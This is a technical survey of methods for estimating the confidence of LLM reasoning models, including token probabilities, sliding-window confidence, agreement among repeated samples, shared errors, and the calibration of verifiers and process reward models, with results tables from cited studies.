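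Bahuguna sampled 64 answers to each of 198 GPQA Diamond questions from Qwen2.5-7B, an instruction-tuned model that writes out its reasoning. For each sample, he measured the log-probability margin between the chosen option letter and the best alternative. Even among samples that disagreed with the model's most common answer, the median margin was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to one in favor of the chosen letter. The true margin can be larger because the interface returned only five tokens per position, which sometimes didn't include a second option letter.

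Across questions, the share of samples with a margin above 10 nats was about 6 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Within a question, the difference was −1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to 2.2, so the margin did not detectably help in choosing between attempts at the same question.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) measured how reasoning changes confidence scores in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The study compared four models on four benchmarks, with and without an instruction to reason first. Sequence probability was the product of the probabilities of the answer tokens alone. Without reasoning, it had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in 13 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs, ahead of agreement among ten samples and the model's own yes-or-no report of confidence. With reasoning, agreement had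 the lowest ECE in 13 of the 16 pairs.

Reasoning improved the calibration of agreement in all 16 settings and worsened that of sequence probability in 13. For InternVL3-9B on MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics, reasoning raised the ECE of sequence probability from 0.047 to 0.200. Even agreement, the better measure, was often poorly calibrated with reasoning, with an ECE that ranged from 0.103 to 0.542.

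Welch and colleagues call the mechanism implicit answer conditioning. To test it, they masked each mention of the model's eventual answer in 3,900 reasoning traces that contained it, then recalculated the probability of that answer. They measured ranking with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

| Condition | Ranking by sequence probability |
| --- | --- |
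| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning with the answer masked | 0.475 |
| Reasoning with as many random tokens masked | 0.210 |

Masking the answer restored most of the lost ranking quality, while masking random tokens did not. This is strong evidence for the mechanism on OK-VQA, a benchmark with short factual answers. The evidence is less clear on MathVista, where masking random tokens substantially worsened the ranking, possibly because it removed necessary mathematical steps.

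Training a model to reason had a similar effect. On MathVista, the ratio for mean entropy over the answer tokens was 0.413 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model without reasoning and −0.056, slightly worse than random, for its reasoning-trained version. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 80.3%, but answer-token entropy no longer helped identify errors.

### DeepConf and the least confident window

DeepConf can be used to detect low-confidence stretches anywhere in a trace. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate top-k token confidence at every position and average it over a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens. They score the trace by its lowest window average, by the mean of the lowest 10% of window averages, or by the average confidence of its last 2,048 tokens (tail confidence).

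The method uses these scores to improve a majority vote. It samples many traces, optionally discards those with low scores, and weights the remaining votes by confidence. The table shows accuracy with 512 traces per question on two mathematics contests, averaged over 64 repetitions.

| Model and contest | Plain majority vote | All votes weighted by whole-trace confidence | Top 10% of traces by tail confidence |
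| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The gains are large for DeepSeek-8B, but Qwen3-32B barely changes and gpt-oss-120b loses 4 points on HMMT. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to confident wrong answers and suggest keeping 90% of the traces as a safer setting. Each contest has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The middle column also keeps every trace, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the window from that of discarding 90% of the traces.

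DeepConf can also stop a weak trace before it finishes. It runs 16 full traces on a question to set a confidence threshold, then stops any later trace whose window confidence falls below it. With gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, the method used 84.7% fewer tokens than the full vote, and its accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for the full vote. Part of the saving came from another rule, which stopped sampling once one answer had 95% of the weighted vote.

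A later test suggests that the lowest-window score may mostly measure length. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 16 traces for each of 500 problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. To control for problem difficulty, Mallappa calculated AUROC only between right and wrong traces for the same problem.

| Score | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
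| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

After controlling for trace length, the lowest-window score did no better than chance. A longer trace has more windows, so its lowest one tends to be lower even if the model is no less confident overall. Averaging over 2,048 tokens would almost eliminate this effect if confidence varied independently from token to token, but confidence drifts slowly. When Mallappa extended the measured part of the same traces from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest-window score on MATH-500 fell by 0.74. With the tokens shuffled, it fell by only 0.15.

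On MATH-500, sampling fewer traces also worked better than stopping traces early. With half the compute of the full vote, it reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for the best stopping rule.

These results show that any confidence score should be compared with trace length, which takes no extra computation to measure. They don't disprove the gains on harder contests with larger models. Only 31 MATH-500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems had both right and wrong traces to compare, and many traces were shorter than one window, so their score was just a plain average.

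### Counting the tokens where two models disagree

Li and colleagues arrived at their method by testing an existing score that multiplies the probabilities of tokens linked to the answer. When they replaced each probability with the same constant, so that only the number of these tokens affected the score, calibration generally improved. This suggested that the count was more useful than the probabilities.

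Their own method selects tokens by comparing two models. A second model reads the finished trace and computes its own next-token probabilities at each position. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions P and Q is

JSD = H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q),

where H is entropy. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If both models are evenly split between "so" and "therefore", the divergence is 0, although the entropy is high. If each gives 95% to a different one of two tokens, it is 0.71. The comparison can therefore ignore a choice of wording that both models find equally open, although two models may also prefer different wording.

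A token counts as divergent if its Jensen-Shannon divergence exceeds a threshold, which Li and colleagues set for each model family using 100 training problems. Confidence starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.09 for each divergent token, reaching its minimum of 0.05 at ten tokens. A combined version raises the trace's mean token probability to the power m + 4, where m is the number of divergent tokens. With a mean probability of 0.95, this gives a confidence of 0.81 for no divergent tokens and 0.49 for ten.

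They tested eight open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on four mathematics benchmarks. The second model was a smaller one from the same family.

| Score | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean token probability | 42.4% | 72.7% |
| One minus mean token entropy | 32.7% | 73.2% |
| Divergent-token count | 13.0% | 75.3% |
| Count combined with mean probability | 13.2% | 80.8% |
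| Process reward model | 18.1% | 90.4% |

The count alone improves calibration much more than it improves ranking. Combining the count with mean probability improves both, but the process reward model, which was trained on labeled examples, still ranks answers far better.

Li and colleagues calculated ECE on samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes mean probability look worse than it would on questions that a model usually gets right. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, the ECE of 45.3% implies an average score of about 0.95. The model was right in 76.1% of attempts, so on its actual mix of right and wrong answers, its scores would be about 19 points too high rather than 45.

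Balancing the sample may also make the count look better than it should. If traces scored 0.5 are right half the time in a balanced sample, traces with that score are right about 80% of the time when the model gets 80% of all attempts right. The fixed formula would then give probabilities that are too low, so a developer would need to recalibrate it on a natural mix of questions.

Longer traces have more tokens that could diverge, so Li and colleagues also checked whether length explained the link between divergent tokens and accuracy. For one model on MATH-500, accuracy fell from at least 97% in traces with no divergent tokens to between 24% and 29% in those with 11 or more. When they divided the count by trace length, accuracy still fell from at least 97% in the tenth of traces with the lowest values to between 45% and 54% in the tenth with the highest. Length therefore doesn't fully explain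 the link, though it may explain part of it.

The black-box version, which used two small Qwen models to score traces from DeepSeek-V3.2, also helped, reducing average ECE from 32.1–40.2% with verbalized confidence to 13.7–16.3% with the count, depending on the prompt. But the count was worse than verbalized confidence at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. On AIME 2024 with the simplest prompt, AUROC fell from 85.5% to 67.1%.

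### Adding up uncertainty instead of averaging it

The entropy of the distribution over complete traces is the sum of the expected token entropies at each step. A trace with many uncertain steps has many possible alternatives, and averaging the token entropies over the length of the trace discards that information.

Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026), in *Free Lunch Uncertainty*, compare sums and means using Rényi entropy, a family of measures that includes ordinary entropy. For order α, it is

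H_α = ln(Σ pⱼ^α) / (1 − α).

Rényi entropy of order α approaches ordinary entropy as α approaches 1, and lower orders give more weight to unlikely alternatives. At order ½, the formula becomes 2 ln Σ √pⱼ. The entropy of the choice between "gaps" and "posts" is then 0.683, close to its ordinary value of 0.673, but the routine token's entropy rises from 0.098 to 0.247.

The researchers computed the score during particle decoding, which extends several partial answers in parallel, copies the promising ones and drops others. At each step, they averaged Σ √pⱼ over 32 partial answers and multiplied the logarithm of that average by two, then added the results across steps. Computing the score requires no extra model calls if a system already uses particle decoding. They tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 500 problems from each benchmark. The table gives the range of AUROC across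 the models.

| Signal from the same run | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summed Rényi entropy, order ½ | 0.834–0.884 | 0.658–0.782 |
| Log-probability of the returned answer's full text | 0.801–0.862 | 0.635–0.744 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.390–0.714 | 0.691–0.820 |
| Agreement among the partial answers once finished | 0.547–0.696 | 0.626–0.718 |
| Length | 0.678–0.852 | 0.479–0.626 |

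The Rényi score was the best signal in six of the eight settings. Mean token entropy was better for two models on GSM8K, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison puts agreement at a disadvantage because the copied partial answers share their early steps, which makes them more alike than independent attempts would be.

On MATH-500, using the mean of ordinary entropy instead of the sum lowered AUROC by 0.11 to 0.48. The sum does better partly because longer answers tend to be for harder problems, but the Rényi score also beat length alone in all eight settings. Among answers of similar length, it still beat log-probability by 0.030 to 0.050 on MATH-500.

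Unlike Mallappa's, these AUROC figures pool answers to different problems, so they don't measure how well the signal distinguishes between attempts at one problem. The answers were also limited to 2,048 tokens, much shorter than many reasoning traces. A developer could add up the same quantity along a single trace without particle decoding. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that this sum beat log-probability by 0.013 to 0.033 in seven settings, but only on answers that particle decoding had selected.

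### How reinforcement learning changes the signal

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if an automatic check finds their answers correct. Entropy usually falls during this training. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that it may fall because the model has stopped making certain errors, stopped varying its wording, or lost some of its correct ways of solving a problem. Average token entropy does not show which of these changes occurred.

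*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the mean log-probabilities of right and wrong responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after reinforcement learning. Before training, right responses generally had higher values. After training, the values were higher for both groups and the gap between them was smaller. Deliberately lowering entropy during training made overconfidence and miscalibration worse.

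A rise in both groups makes old thresholds and calibration corrections unreliable, but a developer can refit them. A narrower gap may be harder to repair, since recalibration generally does not improve ranking. How much ranking worsens also depends on how widely the values vary within each group. The comparison covers one 7-billion-parameter model, so the size of the effect in larger reasoning models is uncertain.

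## Agreement among repeated attempts

Token probabilities describe a single trace, but a developer can also ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. Agreement is the share of attempts that reach the most common answer. If six of K = 8 attempts end in 13, agreement is 0.75. Returning the most common answer is called self-consistency. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, points out that self-consistency began as a way to raise accuracy, not as a measure of confidence.

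Agreement is one of the more informative signals. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight attempts per problem from eight open-weight models. For Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, agreement had an AUROC of 0.918 on MATH-500 and 0.805 on four other benchmarks. But measuring agreement requires generating a full trace for every attempt, and extra attempts don't help when a model makes the same mistake nearly every time.

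### Deciding whether two answers match

Comparing option letters or whole numbers is easy, but free text needs a rule for deciding when two answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy extends agreement to such answers. In its simplest form, it groups the K answers into clusters by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the share of answers in cluster c. Eight matching answers give an entropy of 0, a six–two split gives 0.56, and eight different answers give 2.08. Semantic entropy also uses information that agreement ignores. Splits of 5–3 and 5–1–1–1 both have an agreement of 0.625, but their entropies are 0.66 and 1.07.

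Errors in matching answers can split one cluster into several or merge different ones. Suppose nine attempts produce "1/2" three times, "0.5" twice and "2/3" four times, and the right answer is one half. A program that compares only the text splits the five right answers into two clusters, so the wrong answer wins with four votes. A program that measures the overall similarity of sentences might merge "there are 12 posts" with "there are 13 posts" and report perfect agreement.

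In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured how much poor answer matching harms a majority vote. They sampled 64 answers per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. They matched the answers using SymPy, an algebra program, and then using five weaker methods.

| Matching method | Pairs judged as SymPy judges them | Accuracy of the majority vote |
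| --- | --- | --- |
| SymPy | 100% | 27.9% |
| Identical text | 99.0% | 27.7% |
| Text overlap of at least 0.8 | 97.0% | 27.7% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.85 | 89.4% | 27.2% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.6 | 61.2% | 25.7% |
| Coin flip | 46.7% | 24.6% |

A single attempt was right 24.3% of the time, and voting with SymPy raised that by 3.6 points. The looser embedding rule lost more than half of that gain. These figures measure only the accuracy of the winning answer. Grouping errors may affect the agreement score more, because a split or merged cluster changes the score even when the same answer wins.

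Some questions also have more than one right answer, so attempts can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested uncertainty estimates on 539 factual questions, each in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several (such as naming one of the two main factions in the English Civil War) and one too vague to answer without clarification. Across five models, the prediction rejection ratio of semantic entropy fell from 0.589 on the single-answer questions to 0.429 on those with several right answers, and was 0.444 on a mix of single-answer and vague questions. Vagueness makes the uncertainty estimates too low. All 16 methods compared ranked answers worse under these conditions, so the problem isn't specific to agreement.

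### How much a few attempts can show

With few attempts, the agreement score can take only a few values and is usually too high. In the fence problem, the model answers 13 in 60% of attempts and 12 in the rest, so its score would be 0.60 with unlimited attempts. The table shows how the score behaves with two, four and eight attempts.

| Attempts | Possible scores | Average score | Chance that all attempts match |
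| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5, 1 | 0.76 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.70 | 16% |
| 8 | 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875, 1 | 0.66 | 2% |

The average is too high because the score counts whichever answer happens to be most common among the attempts. The average approaches 0.60 as the number of attempts grows.

Two matching answers are weak evidence of consistency. A model that gives one answer 95% of the time and a single alternative otherwise would produce two matching answers in 91% of cases, but a model that splits 60–40 between two answers would still do so in 52%. Eight attempts separate the two models much better, since all eight answers match in 66% of cases for the first and 2% for the second. Eight attempts also take four times the computation of two, and whether the added precision justifies this depends on how the system uses the score.

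### When the most common answer is wrong

An agreement score measures only how often the model repeats itself, even when the score is estimated without error. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 70% of the time and the right answer the other 30%. As attempts are added, the majority answer becomes more likely to be wrong (78% of the time with three attempts, 90% with nine, and more than 98% with 25), while the agreement score settles at 0.70.

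Agreement cannot distinguish this question from its reverse, where the right answer comes up 70% of the time, just as it cannot for the 60–40 split in the fence problem. Recalibration cannot distinguish them either, because if the majority answer is right for three-quarters of all questions with this split, a calibrated score gives each of them 0.75, including those where the majority answer is almost certainly wrong.

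Bahuguna found that such questions are common when small models face hard science problems. He compared the expected accuracy of one attempt with that of a vote among 64 attempts on GPQA Diamond. Voting made a right answer less likely on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Accuracy can rise even when voting hurts on most problems, because many of the losses are small. A problem that the model gets right in 5% of attempts, for example, can lose at most 5 percentage points. High agreement did not identify the problems where voting was safe. In the group with the highest agreement, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

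Ding found a similar problem in a larger closed model. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question, 265,000 in all, from three versions of GPT-4.1. Agreement correlated positively with a correct majority answer in every setting, but the rank correlation ranged from only 0.20 to 0.59. The full GPT-4.1 had agreement of at least 0.8 on 77% of its GPQA Diamond results, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. On the same questions, GPT-4.1 mini's samples agreed less often, but it was slightly more accurate. The participants did not record which model snapshots they used, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed snapshots and again found higher agreement for GPT-4.1, though the two models were equally accurate.

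### How often reasoning models repeat their errors

None of those models had the reasoning training that this report is mainly about. There is less evidence on reasoning models, but it also shows repeated errors. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) drew five responses per question from eight reasoning models on the US law school admission test. Most of the frontier models scored between 97% and 99% on a set of 1,037 questions. Drawing several responses had no meaningful effect on performance, though models this accurate make few errors that a vote could correct.

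Ding also tested three Claude models that reason internally, with ten attempts at each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached an agreement of at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error rate at the same level of agreement was 20%. These rates are imprecise because there were so few questions, and Ding warns that some GPQA questions appear ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key.

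Ding's results cannot show whether reasoning itself causes the repetition, because reasoning models differ from others in many ways. Althoubi isolated its effect by using Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning from the same weights. The measure was the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If n attempts are wrong and n_a of them give answer a, this is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

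If six attempts are wrong and split four to two between two answers, C is (12 + 2)/30, or 0.47.

| Benchmark and model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500, 8B | 0.509 | 0.379 |
| MATH-500, 32B | 0.487 | 0.297 |
| AIME, 8B | 0.263 | 0.141 |
| AIME, 32B | 0.193 | 0.096 |
| GPQA Diamond, 8B | 0.771 | 0.650 |
| GPQA Diamond, 32B | 0.744 | 0.609 |

Reasoning made wrong answers match more often in all ten comparisons, including four on other benchmarks. Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems where both modes produced at least two errors, because reasoning might leave only the hardest problems unsolved, and those might lead to the same wrong answer in either mode. The increase remained in all nine comparisons with enough problems, and its median was 0.124, close to the original 0.133.

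Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match, but it also makes them rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were right fell from an average of 36.9% without reasoning to 13.6% with it. On MATH-500, voting helped about as much in both modes once Althoubi adjusted for how much each could improve. Agreement was slightly worse for estimating failure risk with reasoning than without it, with AUROCs of 0.918 and 0.952 for the 8B model on MATH-500.

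Althoubi also describes an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2025), who drew 15 samples per question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for detecting errors on which the samples disagreed, but 0.46 for errors on which they all agreed. An AUROC below 0.5 means that these wrong answers tended to look more reliable than right ones. This is expected from the formula, because a unanimous error has an entropy of zero, while many right answers come with some disagreement.

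### Why attempts share errors

Attempts can share an error without influencing each other, because a model that tends to misread a question in one way has that tendency on every attempt. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether such tendencies could account for the agreement behind wrong majorities. They used some runs of a question to estimate how often the model gives each answer, simulated independent votes at those rates, and compared the result with a held-out run.

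For five open-weight models on GPQA Diamond and AIME, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement. In Ding's GPT-4.1 data, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. Letting the model's preferences vary between runs more than accounted for the rest. Such variation is plausible because the participants wrote different prompts. Zhang and colleagues caution that they cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of how the data was collected. For the open-weight models, though, the results imply that drawing more samples with the same prompt only measures the same preference more precisely.

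Training can change how strong and how misleading these preferences are. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) defines false consensus as agreement of at least 75% on a wrong answer. Among problems with agreement above 60%, accuracy rose from 60% to 89% as agreement increased for a model trained with the paper's own method, but fell from 53% to 43% for a model trained with a comparison method. An agreement threshold that works before further training may therefore select the wrong answers afterward.

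### Recovering right answers that lose the vote

A model can sample the right answer even when its majority answer is wrong. *ARBITER* (Cai, Kulik and Choudhury, 2026) measured how often this happens by drawing 24 samples per question from three instruction-tuned, non-reasoning models on three mathematics benchmarks. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B's majority answer was right 94.5% of the time, and one of its two most common answers was right 97.3% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B on high-school mathematics questions, the figures were 78.5% and 91.1%. Drawing 56 samples instead of 24 did not improve majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K for any of the three models.

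Their method, ARBITER, looks for more evidence before it overrules the majority. The model first writes a one-sentence interpretation of the question for each of the two leading answers. It then solves the question 24 more times, stating an interpretation before each solution, and about four more times with one of the earlier interpretations as a hypothesis. The method switches to the second answer if this score is above zero:

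ln((b₂ + 1)/(b₁ + 1)) + r_f ln((f₂ + 1)/(f₁ + 1)) + r_g ln((g₂ + 1)/(g₁ + 1)).

Here b₁ and b₂ are the original votes for the first and second answers, f₁ and f₂ are the votes after a stated interpretation, and g₁ and g₂ are the votes with a given hypothesis. The weights r_f and r_g are the shares of the new attempts that reached either answer. In one example, the first answer was wrong but led the original vote 18 to 4, while the second answer led the later votes 13 to 8 and 4 to 0. The three terms are about −1.34, 0.39 and 1.61, so the total is 0.66 and the method switches to the second answer. The four attempts with a hypothesis alone outweigh the original 18-to-4 lead, so the rule can depend heavily on a few attempts.

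Across all nine pairs of model and benchmark, ARBITER changed 168 answers. It corrected 78 wrong answers, made 35 right ones wrong and replaced 55 wrong answers with other wrong answers. The net gain was 43 correct answers across 6,267 test results, while a perfect choice between the two leading answers would have gained 273. Accuracy gains ranged from zero to 3.0 points. Simpler approaches did worse. For example, asking Qwen3-4B to review its own solutions reduced its accuracy on GSM8K from 94.7% to 93.1%. Cai and colleagues conclude that the majority answer should stand unless further evidence clearly favors another answer.

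### Rewording the question or changing the model

Rewording the question might weaken a tendency the attempts share, but the evidence is mixed. When Cai and colleagues replaced the original vote with one among the answers with stated interpretations, accuracy changed by −1.1 to +0.4 points. The new wording helped only when they added its votes to the original ones.

Wording varied naturally among Ding's participants. For 28% of the GPQA questions given to GPT-4.1, every participant who tried the question got a confident error, meaning agreement of at least 0.8 with no more than 30% of samples correct. On average, only two or three participants tried each question in a given setting, so this doesn't show that the errors would occur with every wording.

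Shuffling the answer options exposes a different kind of false agreement, in which a model favors a position rather than an answer. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, although the margins of error overlapped. The majority answer had the same content under every order for only 35% of the questions. The reasoning models that Ku tested were much less sensitive, and neither shuffling nor rewording meaningfully affected their accuracy. However, this robustness may leave less variation with which to detect their errors.

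A second model's errors are not independent of the first's, even though its training differs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on results from HELM, a public evaluation project, and found that when both models were wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. Models from the same company matched about 2 percentage points more often, and more accurate models also matched more often. Choosing a different provider therefore removes little of the overlap, which may grow as models improve.

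Ding also found shared errors between GPT-4.1 and Claude. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same option on 10 of 14 questions (71%), compared with the 38% expected from each model's overall preference for certain letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of 12 (50%), which was not statistically significantly more than expected.

Even in a large panel, models can agree on the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. On questions where models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote may have done worse partly because weak models counted as much as strong ones, but since the models so often made the same errors,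 their agreement is poor evidence that they confirmed an answer independently.

### Training a model to state sampled uncertainty

Sampling eight answers takes eight times as much computation as sampling one. A developer can instead draw the samples once, during training, and teach the model to state the uncertainty measured from them. Jenane, Walha and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026).

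One way to measure agreement is to sample several answers to each training question, convert each answer to a vector that represents its meaning, and calculate von Neumann entropy from the similarities between the vectors. The entropy is low when the answers are alike and high when they differ. Using degrees of similarity avoids an all-or-nothing decision about whether two answers match. Platt scaling, fitted on questions with known answers, then converts the entropy into a probability of error.

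Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the model to state that probability. The model received a question and an answer it had already written, reasoned about its uncertainty and gave a number u. With a target of t, the reward was

1 − max(0.05, |u − t|).

If the target is 0.30, stating 0.50 earns a reward of 0.80, and stating anything from 0.25 to 0.35 earns the maximum of 0.95. The answer stayed fixed, so the model could not raise its reward by changing it. Once trained, the model needs to generate only one answer and a short passage of reasoning about its uncertainty.

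The researchers trained and tested the model on short factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, then tested it on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K without further training. They compared it with the original model and with a version rewarded for a low Brier score against the actual outcome. All figures are percentages.

| Method | ECE, factual questions | AUROC, factual questions | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
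| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 41.99 | 51.89 | 32.22 | 53.79 |
| Original model, reasoning about its uncertainty | 34.17 | 66.18 | 22.25 | 62.17 |
| Trained on the Brier score | 15.70 | 83.36 | 33.28 | 66.89 |
| Trained on sampled uncertainty | 7.2 | 81.53 | 3.15 | 66.73 |

On factual questions, training on sampled uncertainty cut ECE from 42% to 7.2% and greatly improved the ranking. On GSM8K, ECE was even lower, at 3.15%, but the AUROC was only 66.73%, about the same as for the model trained on the Brier score. The stated probabilities matched the overall error rate on arithmetic well but were much less useful for identifying which answers were wrong.

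The method's training target is also a weakness, because two questions with equally consistent samples get the same target even if the model is right on one and wrong on the other. Platt scaling can raise both targets, but it can't make them different. Training directly on whether answers are correct could in principle teach that difference, and the Brier-trained model did rank factual answers slightly better, though its calibration was worse. Jenane and colleagues tested only one 7-billion-parameter model without reasoning training, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on long reasoning traces.

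## Verifier scores and the cost of their overconfidence

Agreement measures how often a model gives the same answer, so it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. A verifier sometimes can, because it reads the solution and scores whether it is correct. Verifiers can also rank answers well. In *Probability Is Not Enough*, the process reward model clearly beat every token-based score. But verifier scores are often too high, so a system that uses them to decide how many attempts to make can stop far too early.

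### What verifiers learn to predict

An outcome verifier learns from finished solutions labeled right or wrong, usually by comparing the final answer with an answer key. It needs only one label per solution, but a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still counts as right.

A process reward model learns from a label for every step. People can write these labels, another language model can judge the steps, or software can estimate the labels by completing the solution many times. The labels can also differ in meaning. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that detect errors in individual steps from models that predict whether a partial solution will end in a right answer. In the fence problem, "12 posts" is an error, so the first kind should score it near 0, while the second should score it 0.15, the probability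 of success at that point.

A third type of verifier writes a critique before giving a rating. This takes many more tokens than producing a single number, but it lets the verifier redo calculations and compare solutions.

Many reward models learn only which of two responses people prefer, so their scores are not probabilities that a response is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of two responses with rewards of 3.2 and 1.7, where the first is the preferred response.

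### Step labels from repeated continuations

An automatic step label estimates the probability that a solution continued from that step will reach the right answer. If K of N sampled continuations reach it, the label is K/N. Standard training then uses log loss to bring the verifier's score close to that fraction.

These labels are noisy. After "12 posts", where the success probability is 0.15, all eight continuations fail 27% of the time, which gives a label of 0. Exactly one succeeds 38% of the time, which gives a label of 0.125, and two or more succeed otherwise. Using 16 continuations per step reduces the chance of a zero label to 7%, but labeling a 20-step solution then takes 320 continuations.

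Like the success probability itself, the labels depend on the generator, the model that writes the continuations.

### Turning step scores into one score

A system that compares finished solutions needs one score for each, and multiplying the step scores is one way to get it. If cₜ is 1 when step t is correct, the probability that all T steps are correct is

P(c₁ = 1) × P(c₂ = 1 | c₁ = 1) × … × P(c_T = 1 | c₁ = … = c_{T−1} = 1).

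The product therefore treats each score as the probability that a step is correct given that every earlier step was correct. Errors in different steps need not be independent. Suppose the first step is correct with probability 0.9, and the second is correct with probability 0.8 if the first is correct and 0.3 if it is wrong. The probability that both are correct is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The second step's overall probability of being correct is 0.75, but multiplying 0.9 by 0.75 would give 0.675, which is too low because it counts the risk of a wrong first step twice.

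Some training data fits this conditional reading. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes labels that mark only the position of the first error, because it can be unclear what makes a step correct after that.

Multiplying the step scores gives the wrong estimate when each score predicts eventual success. In the fence problem, the success probability is 0.60 after the division and 0.90 after "12 gaps". The product is 0.54, but the chance of a right answer is now 0.90. The last score is the right one to use here because it already takes the earlier steps into account.

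The table compares four rules on two invented solutions.

| Rule | Ten steps scored 0.95 | Nine steps scored 0.98, with the fourth of ten scored 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The product of the step scores falls as a solution gets longer, reaching 0.36 for twenty steps scored 0.95 each. The minimum avoids this but does not reflect the accumulated risk of many slightly doubtful steps. The last score misses the bad fourth step if the verifier judges each step separately, and the mean dilutes it. Li, Huang and colleagues nevertheless use the mean as their basic score for a solution. Even if the product correctly gives the probability that no step contains an error, the probability of a right answer can be higher, because a solution can recover from a mistake.

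### How far the scores overestimate success

Park and colleagues tested whether process reward models predict success probabilities accurately. Their main verifier was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was then the best small open model on a benchmark for process reward models. It scored partial solutions from six generators on MATH-500 and on 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They estimated the true success probabilities by having the generator complete each partial solution eight times. The table gives the ECE before and after they calibrated the verifier.

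| Generator | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

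The last two generators are reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the uncalibrated scores were off by about 51 percentage points on average, and overestimates accounted for 97% of the squared error.

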